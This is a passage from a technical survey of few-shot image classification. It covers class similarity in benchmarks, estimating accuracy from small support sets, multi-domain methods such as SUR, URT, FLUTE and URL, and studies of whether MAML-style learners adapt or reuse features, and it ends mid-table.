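where $|c|$ is the number of images in a class and $|a|$ the number in the smallest category that contains both classes. The coarsity of a task is the average of $D^2$ over its pairs of classes. If all classes are the same size and the smallest shared category holds 8 classes, *D* is 2 ln 8, or 4.2, and its square is 17. If the two classes share only the top category, with all 160 classes, the square is 103. The median coarsity of randomly drawn tasks was 85.

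Bennequin and colleagues then drew 5,000 tasks with a sampler that favours related classes but uses every class about equally often. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, the accuracy of Prototypical Networks fell from 82.79% to 70.77%. It was 59.72% on the quarter of tasks with the most closely related classes and 80.41% on the quarter with the least related. Triantafillou and colleagues had looked for the same effect in two-class ImageNet tasks and found some sign of it among the training classes but none among the test classes.

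Bennequin and colleagues tested six methods, which ranked nearly the same at every level of coarsity. So although random class sampling exaggerates how well learners work, it did not make the wrong method look best in this test. Meta-Dataset partly avoids the exaggeration through its WordNet sampling and its fine-grained datasets.

The number of classes affects accuracy even more. Bennequin and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on Danish Fungi 2020, which has 1,604 classes. With five support images per class, Prototypical Networks classified 60.53% of images correctly in 5-way tasks and 17.69% in 100-way tasks. No method exceeded 20% in the 100-way tasks, where random guessing gives 1%.

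### How reliable a score is for a single task

Benchmark averages show how well a method works over hundreds of tasks. A hospital with 25 labelled X-rays has one task and needs to know whether its own classifier is accurate enough. It has no large labelled query set, so it has to estimate accuracy from the support set.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) tested four ways of doing this by comparing the estimates with the accuracy on a query set several times larger than the support set. One of its test collections was Meta-Album (Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues, 2022), which contains 30 datasets from ten domains. The table shows the Meta-Album results for Prototypical Networks in 5-way 5-shot tasks, where the true average accuracy was 47.74%.

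| Estimate from the support set | Average estimate (%) | Average error on a single task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out part of the support set once | 46.73 | 15.78 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 46.30 | 9.06 |
| Leave one image out at a time | 44.07 | 9.77 |
| Bootstrap (resample with replacement) | 39.44 | 10.58 |

Five-fold cross-validation estimates average accuracy across tasks almost correctly, but its estimate for a typical task is off by 9 points. Most of that error is unavoidable because each estimate uses only 25 held-out predictions.

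Estimating accuracy by leaving out one image at a time can fail completely. For MAML on Meta-Album, the estimate was 15.24%, below the 20% expected from guessing, when the true accuracy was 47.10%. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest class imbalance is the cause. Removing an image leaves its class with four examples while the others have five, so the test image always belongs to the smaller class.

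The estimates are not much better for choosing between methods. When five learners were ranked on each task by their estimated accuracy from the support set, the correlation with their true ranking averaged at most about 0.4. On Meta-Album, picking the learner with the best estimate for each task gave at most 58.62% accuracy, while using the Baseline for every task gave 59.36%. Picking the learner that was actually best for each task would have given 63.53%. Tuning the Baseline by cross-validation raised accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-FS and 2.8 on miniImageNet but lowered it by 0.9 on Meta-Album, which is within the margin of error.

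### Mixed benchmarks in current use

Meta-Dataset takes up about 210 GiB and needs 12 to 24 hours of conversion before training starts. Bennequin and colleagues counted 21 papers that used it in 2020 and 2021, compared with 92 for tieredImageNet. It remained in use after that, and the public leaderboard *Few-Shot Image Classification on Meta-Dataset* includes a method from December 2024. Newer collections include Meta-Album and *Meta Omnium* (2023), which covers segmentation, regression and locating key points in images as well as classification.

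Most of the cross-domain studies from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections instead use the four BSCD-FSL datasets, often with CUB, Cars, Places and Plantae. Their learners train on one source at a time, as do those of Galan-Cuenca and colleagues, so the results cannot show whether pooling several sources would have helped.

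## Methods for combining several training domains

Training on eight datasets at once gives a learner much higher accuracy on handwriting, sketches and aircraft than training on ImageNet alone, but lower accuracy on new ImageNet classes. Researchers have tried several ways to keep the gain without the loss. Some train a separate network for each dataset and choose among them for each task. Others share one network and adjust it with a few parameters for each domain, or train one network to imitate eight others. These methods raise accuracy on new classes from the training datasets. On datasets not used in training, a network trained only on ImageNet does about as well once it adapts to the support set.

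### Why a plain mixture can do worse

In a plain mixture, all the datasets share one feature extractor $f_\phi$, and each dataset τ has its own classifier $h_\tau$. Li, Liu and Bilen (2021), in *Universal Representation Learning from Multiple Domains for Few-shot Classification*, write the training objective as

$$\min_{\phi,h}\;\sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D_\tau|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_\tau}\ell\big(h_\tau(f_\phi(x)),y\big),$$

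where *K* is the number of datasets, $|D_\tau|$ the number of images in dataset τ and ℓ the classification loss. Dividing by $|D_\tau|$ keeps the largest dataset from dominating the sum, but small datasets then repeat far more often. Each training step uses 448 images from ImageNet and 64 from each of the other seven datasets, for 240,000 steps. Textures has about 4,000 training images, so the network sees each of them about 3,900 times, compared with about 120 times for each ImageNet image. It may memorise the textures long before it has learned all it can from ImageNet. Datasets also differ in difficulty, so the best moment to stop training on one may be too early or too late for another.

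The datasets can also pull the shared weights in different directions. Each dataset's loss has its own gradient, and two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Suppose the gradients for two shared weights are (3, 1) for photographs and (−1, 1) for handwriting. The update follows their sum, (2, 2). For a small step, the loss on photographs falls by 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 times the step size, compared with 10 times the step size if the update had followed the photographs' gradient alone. The loss on handwriting changes by −1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 0, so the step does not improve the network on handwriting.

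Li, Liu and Bilen cite earlier work that attributes poor results from training on several domains together to interference between tasks and to differences in size and difficulty. They did not measure the gradients in their own network, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

The mixture was compared with eight networks trained on one dataset each, using whichever of the eight scored best on each test dataset. The mixture scored lower on seven of the 13 datasets, including fungi (61.9% against 65.8%) and COCO (49.7% against 53.5%), and higher on the other six, including birds (78.6% against 71.2%). The averages were nearly the same, at 77.0% against 76.8% on new classes from the eight training datasets and 63.1% against 62.9% on the five held-out datasets. Since choosing the single-dataset networks by test score gave them an advantage, the mixture is a better baseline than its reputation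 suggests.

### Selecting among separate networks

In *Selecting Relevant Features from a Multi-domain Representation for Few-shot Classification*, Dvornik, Schmid and Mairal (2020) trained one ResNet-18 on each of the eight datasets, and no single network was best for every task. On five of the datasets, the network trained on that dataset did best. On the other three, which contain birds, textures and flowers, the ImageNet network did better by 7 to 13 points. On MNIST's handwritten digits, which were held out from training, the network trained on Omniglot's characters scored 90.9% and the ImageNet network 77.2%.

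Joining the outputs of all eight networks does not work either, because the irrelevant ones add noise. Li, Liu and Bilen tested this by finding the most similar image to each test image. For aircraft, that image belonged to the same class 44.3% of the time with the joined features and 80.3% with the plain mixture.

The method of Dvornik and colleagues, SUR (Selecting from Universal Representations), gives each network a weight for each task. It scales each network's feature vector to length 1, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1, and joins the results:

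$$f_\lambda(x)=\big(\lambda_1\hat f_1(x),\ldots,\lambda_K\hat f_K(x)\big).$$

The program computes the class means $c_j$ from these vectors and adjusts the weights to reduce the classification loss on the *n* support images:

$$L(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i}\Big[\log\sum_j e^{\cos(f_\lambda(x_i),\,c_j)}-\cos\big(f_\lambda(x_i),c_{y_i}\big)\Big].$$

The method starts all the weights at 0.5 and adjusts them over 40 gradient steps, while the networks stay fixed. It then assigns each query image to the class with the most similar mean.

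Suppose the task is to tell apart two unfamiliar written symbols, A and B, given two support images of each. Three networks are available, one trained on handwriting, one on photographs and one on flowers, and each outputs two numbers.

| Image | Handwriting network | Photograph network | Flower network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
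| First B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Second B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Query (an A) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The handwriting network separates the classes, the photograph network gives every image the same vector, and the flower network separates them only partly. With equal weights, the first A has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the mean of A and 0.46 to the mean of B, so its loss is ln(e^0.98 + e^0.46) − 0.98 = 0.47. The loss for the second A is 0.54, and the B images have the same two losses, so the average is 0.50. The next table shows how the loss and the query's similarities change with the weights.

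| Weights (handwriting, photographs, flowers) | Support loss | Query's similarity to A | Query's similarity to B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.84 | B (wrong) |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.66 | A |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |

Reducing the support loss moves the weight to the handwriting network, and the prediction for the query becomes correct. In the experiments, most weights also ended up close to 0 or 1.

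SUR has a weakness when each class has only one support image. The class mean is then the image itself, so the image's similarity to its own class is 1 whatever the weights. SUR can reduce the loss only by making images of different classes less similar, which favours networks that respond to any difference, relevant or not. This may explain why SUR averages only 49.6% on the held-out datasets in 5-way 1-shot tasks.

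Liu, Hamilton and colleagues (2020), in *A Universal Representation Transformer Layer for Few-Shot Image Classification*, train the selection step in advance instead. Their URT layer takes the same eight frozen networks and computes the weights by attention. For class *c* and network *i*, let $r_i(S_c)$ be the mean feature vector of the support images, and $r(S_c)$ the eight mean vectors joined together. The score is

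$$\beta_{i,c}=\frac{(W^q r(S_c)+b^q)^\top(W^k r_i(S_c)+b^k)}{\sqrt l},$$

where the matrices *W* and vectors *b* are trained and *l* is the length of the two vectors being compared. A softmax over the networks turns the scores into weights, and averaging over the classes gives one weight $\alpha_i$ per network. The new feature vector is the sum $\sum_i\alpha_i r_i(x)$. The layer does this twice with separate matrices and joins the two results.

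Liu and colleagues trained the URT layer on 10,000 episodes. At test time it needs no gradient steps and takes 0.04 seconds per task, compared with 0.43 seconds for SUR. Training helps most when the support set contains little information. On the held-out datasets, URT beats SUR by 7.9 points in 5-way 1-shot tasks but scores slightly below it with the usual larger support sets. Li, Liu and Bilen suggest that the layer may overfit because it has only eight datasets to learn from.

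The layer is also larger than it needs to be. With the published settings it has about 9.4 million weights, almost as many as a ResNet-18, and 8.4 million of them are in the two $W^q$ matrices. Removing $W^q$ lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points on any dataset, while removing $W^k$ lowered it by 14 points on ImageNet and 22 on fungi.

Training one network on several similar datasets can work better than training a separate network on each. Dvornik and colleagues merged similar datasets and trained three networks instead of eight, one on Omniglot and Quick Draw and another on five datasets of photographs. Average accuracy on the training datasets rose from 75.6% to 79.3%, with a gain of 11 points on the bird dataset, and the method ran twice as fast. Accuracy on the held-out datasets fell by about a point. These results suggest that a small dataset benefits from sharing a network with similar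 ones.

Guo and colleagues also tried selection on BSCD-FSL, using cross-validation to choose layers from five pre-trained networks. Their method adds layers one at a time and keeps each one only if it lowers the cross-validation error. Averaged over the four targets, accuracy was 0.8 points higher than with a single fine-tuned network when each class had five support images, and 1.7 points higher with 50. Most of this gain comes from having five networks, since joining all their layers without selection did almost as well.

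### One network with scale and shift parameters

Storing eight networks takes a lot of memory, and much of what they compute may be the same. A more compact design keeps one network and changes only the scale and offset of its feature channels for each domain or task. Channel $f_i$ becomes $\gamma_i f_i+\beta_i$. Tseng and colleagues used the same operation with random values, but here the values come from data.

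*Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* (Requeima, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) presents CNAPs, in which a second network predicts the values from the support set.

1. A small encoder turns the support images into one vector that describes the task.
2. For each layer of a frozen ResNet-18, a further small network takes this vector and a summary of how the earlier layers have adapted, and outputs γ and β.
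3. Another network turns the adapted features of each class's support images into the weights of a linear classifier.
4. The adapted network and classifier label the query images.

The task-specific scale and shift values amount to less than 0.7% of the model, and the method takes no gradient steps at test time. Requeima and colleagues first trained the main network on ImageNet, then froze it and trained the adaptation networks on episodes from all the datasets. Training all the networks together worked badly. They suggest that the main network, which has far more weights, learned to handle all the tasks itself and left nothing for the adaptation networks to learn.

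*Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification* (2019) introduced Simple CNAPs, which replaces the predicted classifier with a fixed formula, the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_k(x)=\tfrac12\,(f(x)-\mu_k)^\top Q_k^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_k).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the mean of class *k* and $Q_k$ its covariance matrix, which describes how much the class varies in each direction. A difference of 2 counts for much more in a direction where images of the class typically differ by 0.5 than in one where they typically differ by 2. A handful of images cannot give a reliable covariance, so the method blends in the covariance of the whole support set (*Enhancing Few-Shot Image Classification with Unlabelled Examples*, 2020). It gives this shared covariance more weight when the class has few images.

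According to *Beyond Simple Meta-Learning* (2022), the change removed only 788,485 weights, or 3.2% of the original model. The original therefore has about 24.6 million weights, more than twice as many as a ResNet-18, and most of the additional weights belong to the adaptation networks.

Scaling and shifting a shared network's features cannot supply a feature that the network never learned. Dvornik and colleagues tested this with a version of SUR that uses one ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a set of scale and shift values for each of the other seven datasets. It scored 48.2% on fungi and 75.7% on sketches, compared with 63.1% and 81.3% for eight separate networks, but it beat the separate networks by 5 points on birds and 8 points on flowers. CNAPs and Simple CNAPs, which also take their main weights from ImageNet alone, score 50.2% and 49.1% on fungi.

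FLUTE (Few-shot Learning with a Universal Template) trains the shared weights on all the datasets instead. Triantafillou, Larochelle and colleagues (2021), in *Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization*, use a ResNet-18 in which every image updates the convolutional weights, but only images from dataset *m* update that dataset's scale and shift values, $\Psi_m$. A separate small network learns to recognise which dataset a batch of images came from. For a new task with support set *S*, its probabilities $p_m(S)$ give the starting values

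$$\Psi^{init}=\sum_m p_m(S)\,\Psi_m.$$

The program then adjusts these values with six gradient steps on the support set and assigns each test image to the class with the nearest mean. The recogniser gives most of its weight to Quick Draw's sketches when the test images are MNIST's digits, and to ImageNet when they come from COCO.

Accuracy depends heavily on the starting values. On Omniglot, starting from the ImageNet values gives 75.6%, starting from neutral values, which leave the channels unchanged, gives 91.2%, and starting from the blend gives 93.2%. On COCO, neutral values give only 42.5%, compared with 50.0% for the blend. Taking the values of the single most likely dataset works nearly as well as blending. The six steps did not help on some datasets, and on COCO and CIFAR-100 they lowered accuracy even on the support set. Triantafillou and colleagues had chosen the number of steps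 and the learning rate on validation classes from the training datasets, which may differ too much from new domains.

### Compressing several networks into one

Universal Representation Learning (URL), the method of Li, Liu and Bilen, starts from eight separate networks like SUR but uses them only during training. The program freezes them and trains one new ResNet-18, the student, on all the datasets with the objective

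$$\min\sum_{\tau}\frac1{|D_\tau|}\sum_{x,y}\Big[\ell\big(h_\tau(f(x)),y\big)+\lambda^p_\tau\,\ell^p+\lambda^f_\tau\,\ell^f\big(A_\tau f(x),f^*_\tau(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of the plain mixture. The second, $\ell^p$, penalises differences between the student's class probabilities and those of the network trained on dataset τ. The third compares the student's features with that network's features $f^*_\tau(x)$, after a matrix $A_\tau$ maps the student's features into a comparable form. The weights of the last two terms are four times as large for ImageNet as for the other datasets.

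Eight networks trained separately arrange their features in unrelated ways, so the student cannot match them all number by number. The third term therefore uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar every pair of images in a batch is in each network, then compares the two sets of similarities. With only a squared distance between the features, average accuracy was 77.9% on the training datasets and 68.0% on the held-out ones. CKA alone gave 79.6% and 70.1%, and CKA with the probability term gave 80.4% and 70.6%.

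At test time, URL keeps the student fixed and trains only the final matrix, which the adapter method later adopted. Most of URL's lead over the plain mixture on the held-out datasets comes from this matrix. Without it, the student's lead is only 1.9 points.

Compression reduces the computation needed to use the model but makes it harder to extend. Adding a ninth domain requires one more network in SUR, and could be done in FLUTE by training a new set of scale and shift values. URL needs a ninth network and then a new student trained on all nine datasets.

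### Accuracy and cost

The accuracy figures below come from Li, Liu and Bilen, who scored the methods on Meta-Dataset after a correction to its image shuffling. They reran SUR and URT and took the figures for FLUTE from its own paper. The correction lowered SUR's score on Traffic Signs from the published 70.4% to 49.8%.

The cost columns count ResNet-18-sized networks and single-image passes through such a network, for a 5-way 5-shot task with 25 support and 75 query images. A backward pass counts as one pass.

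| Method | Eight training datasets, new classes (%) | Five held-out datasets (%) | Networks stored | Image passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAPs | 71.6 | – | about 2 | 100 |
| Simple CNAPs | 74.6 | 65.8 | about 2 | 100 |
| SUR | 75.2 | 63.1 | 8 | 800 |
| URT | 76.7 | 62.4 | about 9 | 800 |
| FLUTE | 76.2 | 69.9 | about 1 | 375 |
| URL | 80.0 | 69.3 | about 1 | 100 |
| URL with adapters | 80.2 | 77.2 | about 1.1 | 2,075 |

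SUR and URT put all 100 images (25 support and 75 query) through eight networks, which makes 800 image passes. FLUTE makes six forward and six backward passes over the support images and one forward pass over the query images, for a total of 25 × 12 + 75 = 375. The adapters take 40 training steps, each with a forward and a backward pass over the support images, so their total is 25 × 80 + 75 = 2,075. The figures for CNAPs exclude the small encoder.

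Among the methods without adapters, URL is the most accurate on the training datasets and takes no more compute to run than any other. Selection is the least accurate on the held-out datasets and needs the most storage. FLUTE and URL are within a point of each other on the held-out datasets. The table does not include the compute used for training. URL requires training nine networks, eight of which are not needed afterward.

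### Whether general pre-training has replaced these designs

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that varied training data makes the shared weights more general. When they trained FLUTE's shared network on ImageNet alone, accuracy on the held-out datasets fell from 69.9% to 57.8%. But that network was weak even on ImageNet's own test classes, where it scored 46.9%, compared with 55.8% for the ImageNet network of Li, Liu and Bilen with plain class means.

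The adapter experiments of Li, Liu and Bilen allow a fairer comparison because they applied the same adaptation to networks trained in different ways. The table shows averages calculated from their scores for each dataset, which predate the shuffling correction. The ResNet-34 also used larger images, 224 × 224 pixels instead of 84 × 84.

| Training data and network | Eight datasets, class means (%) | Five held-out, class means (%) | Eight datasets, adapters (%) | Five held-out, adapters (%) |
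|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Plain mixture of eight, ResNet-18 | 77.0 | 63.1 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
| URL, ResNet-18 | 79.2 | 64.9 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| ImageNet only, ResNet-34 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 80.5 |

Without adaptation, training on several datasets improves accuracy everywhere. With adapters, the ImageNet-trained network comes within half a point of URL on the held-out datasets and beats the network trained on a plain mixture of datasets by 3 points. The larger ImageNet-trained network beats every multi-domain ResNet-18. On the eight training datasets, however, URL leads the ImageNet-trained network of the same size by almost 10 points.

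Training on several domains therefore helps mainly when the test task comes from one of them. However, the held-out datasets may favour ImageNet because three of the five contain everyday photographs. On MNIST, the adapted ImageNet ResNet-18 is still 2.8 points behind URL.

Work from 2025 follows both approaches. *FAD* (2025) still trains on the eight datasets, tests on the five held-out ones and compares its results with those of SUR, URT and URL. Like the adapter experiments, it uses different learning rates for different domains. *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) adds a training objective to existing multi-domain methods and reports better generalisation with less time and memory. Unlike FLUTE and URL, it does not require knowing which dataset each task comes from during training.

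*Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) instead uses pre-trained networks. Its 17 test datasets include the four from BSCD-FSL but leave out ImageNet, because most of the networks had already trained on all 1,000 of its classes. General pre-training has become an alternative to multi-domain training but has not fully replaced it. Judging by the scores above, a stronger general network with good adaptation works better for a new kind of image. Including a domain in the training still helps with new classes from that domain when it already has plenty of labelled data.

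## Whether high scores come from learning at test time or from reused features

A few-shot learner may score well because it learns the new classes from the support set, or because its feature extractor already separates them and the support set only supplies their names. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by freezing parts of the network at test time and by hiding the support labels. On miniImageNet, freezing the extractor lowers accuracy by about two points, and hiding the labels lowers it by about eleven. Hiding the labels lowers accuracy more when the test images come from a new domain, but the evidence that the features have to change there is weaker.

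### Freezing the layers that MAML would adapt

MAML updates all its weights on the support set, so it appears to learn at test time. The last layer has to change, because its first output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether the feature extractor below the last layer also changes in any useful way.

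They trained a four-layer network with MAML on miniImageNet, then blocked the test-time updates of some layers. The table shows 5-way accuracy in percent.

| Frozen layers of the extractor | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| First | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| First two | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| First three | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| All four | 46.3 | 61.0 |

The paper concludes from these differences that the updates have hardly any effect. That is fair for 1-shot tasks, but the 2.1-point drop on 5-shot tasks is several times the variation between training runs (about half a point), so the updates do help somewhat when there are more images to learn from.

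The researchers also compared each layer's output before and after the updates, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Every layer of the extractor scored above 0.9, while the network's last layer scored below 0.5. The pattern was the same a third of the way through training.

This led to a simpler method, ANIL (almost no inner loop), which updates only the last layer in both training and testing. It scored 61.5% on 5-shot miniImageNet, against 63.1% for MAML, and 96.2% on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, against 93.7%. It was 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and 4.1 times as fast at test time.

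Raghu and colleagues then removed the last layer as well and classified queries by a similarity vote over the support images, much as in Matching Networks. Accuracy was 62.2%, although no weights changed at test time. The same vote on the features of an untrained network gave 43.2%. Guessing would give 20%, so more than half of the improvement over guessing needed no training.

All these image experiments used Omniglot or miniImageNet, with training and test classes from the same collection. The paper leaves more varied benchmarks to future work.

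### A plain classifier on fixed features

If accuracy depends mostly on the features, episodes may be unnecessary for learning them. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) followed much the same procedure as the Baseline of Chen and colleagues. For each support set, they fitted a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to the frozen features of a ResNet-12. This scored 79.64% on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, compared with 78.63% for MetaOptNet, the best earlier meta-learner with the same kind of network. The two were about level on 1-shot tasks. Training a second copy of the network to imitate the first raised the 5-shot score to 82.14%.

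Raghu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. In their test, features from ordinary classification scored 54.4% and features from MAML 61.5%. With a four-layer network, Tian and colleagues got 71.56% for ordinary training, against a published 63.11% for MAML. Their network had twice as many channels per layer, and they fitted a classifier where Raghu and colleagues used the similarity vote. On the ResNet-12 features, switching from a nearest-neighbour rule to logistic regression raised accuracy from 69.96% to 78.31%.

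Those 8 points also show that a model with a frozen extractor can still learn from 25 labelled images. With one image per class, the model has much less to learn from, and the two rules performed about equally well once the feature vectors had the same length.

The fixed features also worked outside the training domain. With ImageNet as the only source of training data, Tian and colleagues' plain classifier on these features averaged 68.02% accuracy across the ten datasets of Meta-Dataset. The best of the benchmark's original learners, picked separately for each dataset, averaged 60.94% and did better only on aircraft.

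The original learners in that comparison were weak, so adapting the extractor may still help. Li, Liu and Bilen trained adapter weights inside the extractor, which helped mainly on datasets outside the training pool, as one would expect if reused features are enough only near the source domain.

### Adapting only the extractor

*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) argues that feature reuse depends on source and target being similar. Its method, body only update in inner loop, reverses ANIL by freezing the last layer during the test-time updates, so the extractor has to move each class's feature vectors towards a fixed direction. The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent for four-layer networks.

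| Trained on | Tested on | MAML | ANIL | BOIL | Lead of BOIL over ANIL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 61.75 | 63.04 | 66.45 | 3.4 |
| miniImageNet | CUB | 53.09 | 55.82 | 60.92 | 5.1 |
| miniImageNet | Cars | 44.56 | 46.55 | 50.64 | 4.1 |
| CUB | CUB | 69.66 | 70.93 | 75.96 | 5.0 |
| CUB | Cars | 41.24 | 43.05 | 47.30 | 4.3 |
| Cars | Cars | 53.23 | 61.95 | 75.18 | 13.2 |
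| Cars | miniImageNet | 30.64 | 35.38 | 44.51 | 9.1 |
| Cars | CUB | 32.18 | 37.99 | 45.91 | 7.9 |

BOIL has the highest accuracy in every row, and the paper emphasises the cross-domain ones. But its lead over ANIL depends more on the training dataset than on whether the domain changes. The lead is 3 to 5 points for networks trained on miniImageNet or birds and 8 to 13 points for networks trained on cars. It is largest within a single domain, when networks are both trained and tested on cars.

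Much of BOIL's lead also comes from ANIL's last layer, which gets a single update per task in these experiments. When the researchers discarded that layer and assigned each query to the class mean with the highest cosine similarity, ANIL's accuracy on cars after miniImageNet training rose from 46.55% to 49.62%, against 50.64% for BOIL. This removed three quarters of BOIL's lead on cars without changing ANIL's feature extractor. On miniImageNet, ANIL scored 66.11% and BOIL 66.45% in the same test.

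BOIL's extractor changes at test time. Its features, scored by class means, reached 30.33% accuracy on cars before the updates and 50.40% after. Nearly all the change is in the last of the four layers. BOIL thus learns a lot from the support set, but it ends up only about a point above the accuracy ANIL's features had from the start.

BOIL is also sensitive to its settings. Letting the last layer learn at a tenth of the extractor's rate lowered accuracy on miniImageNet from 66.45% to 38.81%. Oh, Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suit BOIL better than MAML and ANIL, but report that BOIL still scores higher when each method uses its best settings. All three methods use normalisation statistics from the test batch, so their scores are transductive.

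How much MAML reuses its features instead of changing them also depends on the benchmark's training tasks. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021) repeated the measurements on miniImageNet and found even less change than Raghu and colleagues had. But *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) found large changes after training MAML only on synthetic tasks that required them.

In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022), the meta-learning method MAML and ordinary pre-training scored about the same on synthetic tasks with little variety, but pre-training scored higher as variety increased. The two methods learned quite different features even on the low-variety tasks, where their scores were similar.

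### Larger classifiers on frozen networks

Methods from 2025 have made frozen extractors competitive again on new domains. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* keeps a pre-trained network frozen and trains a classifier, the MIV-head, on each support set. The MIV-head uses features of individual image patches from several of the network's blocks, whereas most classifiers use only the final vector. It is based on the assumption that some support images are more informative than others, so it builds a new prototype of each class for every query, weighting the images by attention.

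The comparison tested every method on the same 600 tasks per dataset. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the nine datasets in Meta-Dataset other than ImageNet. The ResNet uses the adapters of Li, Liu and Bilen, and the transformer uses a similar method.

| Network, pre-trained on ImageNet | Class means | Adapters inside the network | MIV-head on the frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 62.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
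| ResNet-50, without labels | 63.3 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Small vision transformer, without labels | 69.8 | 80.3 | 79.1 |

With the first network, training on the support set added 15.6 points although no weight in the extractor changed. A fixed extractor therefore doesn't mean that a method learns nothing at test time. The MIV-head for a ResNet-50 has 15.7 million trainable weights, almost three times as many as the adapters, and they were trained on Meta-Dataset's large support sets.

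The gain varied a lot. Accuracy rose from 54.7% with class means to 84.4% on aircraft, but only from 24.3% to 25.9% on chest X-rays. Adapters did better on CIFAR-10, scoring 89.7% compared with 84.7%.

### Classifying without the support labels

Freezing a learner's weights does not show how much it depends on its labelled examples, because even computing class means requires the labels. Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019) tested this dependence directly in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?* by hiding the labels.

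Two puzzles illustrate the difference. In the first, the reader sorts eight handwritten Mongolian letters into three groups. A reader who knows no Mongolian can do it, because grouping by character is familiar. In the second, the shapes differ in outline, colour and border, and nobody can tell which property defines the classes without labelled examples, so only this puzzle requires learning from a support set.

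Their method, **Centroid Networks**, trains a Prototypical Network with labels in the usual way and changes only the test.

1. The learner receives the support images without labels, along with the number of classes and the number of images in each.
2. The feature extractor turns each image into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into as many groups as there are classes and finds the centre of each group.
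4. The program matches groups to classes so that as many support images as possible end up with their true label.
5. Each query image gets the class of the nearest centre.

The clustering step is a version of K-means that forces the groups to have the right sizes. When all classes have equally many images, it solves

$$\min_{p,c}\;\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-c_j\rVert^2-\gamma H(p),\qquad \sum_j p_{ij}=\frac1N,\quad \sum_i p_{ij}=\frac1K.$$

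Here $x_i$ is the vector of support image *i*, $c_j$ is the centre of group *j*, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of the total weight that links image *i* to group *j*. There are *N* images and *K* groups. The entropy term *H* favours spread-out assignments and makes the problem quick to solve. The program alternates between finding the best assignments for the current centres and moving each centre to the weighted average of its images.

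The six support vectors from the earlier 3-way 2-shot example show how this can fail. Class A had (0, 1) and (2, 1), class B had (3, 0) and (3, 2), and class C had (0, 3) and (2, 3). Ignoring the entropy term, the tightest division into pairs groups (0, 1) with (0, 3), (2, 1) with (3, 0), and (3, 2) with (2, 3). Every group mixes two classes, so no matching of groups to classes labels more than three of the six images correctly. The learner assigned the query (1.8, 1.2) to A when it had labels. Without them, the query's nearest group contains one image from A and one from B. Two matchings tie for best, and one labels that group A while the other labels it B.

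Step 4 uses the support labels, but only to match five groups to five classes. There are 120 ways to do this, so the labels supply about 7 bits of information. There are about 620 trillion ways to label 25 images with five per class, so a full labelling takes about 49 bits, and the clustering has to supply the other 42. In 1-shot tasks, each image would form its own group and the matching would simply restore the labels, so the test makes sense only with several images per class.

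The table compares Centroid Networks with Prototypical Networks on 5-way 5-shot tasks. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above chance (20%) remains without labels.

| Task | Network | With labels (%) | Without labels (%) | Loss (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 4 layers | 99.7 | 99.1 | 0.6 | 99% |
| miniImageNet | ResNet-12 | 80.53 | 69.86 | 10.7 | 82% |
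| tieredImageNet | ResNet-12 | 84.03 | 75.36 | 8.7 | 86% |
| CUB | 4 layers | 75.33 | 66.13 | 9.2 | 83% |
| miniImageNet to CUB | 4 layers | 62.52 | 47.01 | 15.5 | 64% |
| miniImageNet to CUB | ResNet-12 | 61.38 | 44.62 | 16.8 | 59% |

Omniglot in this form hardly tests learning from labels. On miniImageNet, the score without labels was 69.86%, higher than the 68.20% that Snell and colleagues reported with labels and a smaller network. A higher score on this benchmark can therefore come entirely from a better feature extractor.

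### Whether cross-domain benchmarks test adaptation better

Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on cross-domain benchmarks depends much more on the support labels, so these benchmarks better test how well a learner adapts. The two bird tests with the four-layer network support the first claim. With the same method and a similar test, hiding the labels lowered accuracy by 9.2 points after training on birds and by 15.5 points after training on miniImageNet.

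The evidence from Meta-Dataset is more mixed. The table shows accuracy in percent with ImageNet as the only source, and how much accuracy drops for both kinds of training when the labels are hidden.

| Test dataset | With labels | Without labels | Loss, ImageNet only (points) | Loss, all eight sources (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
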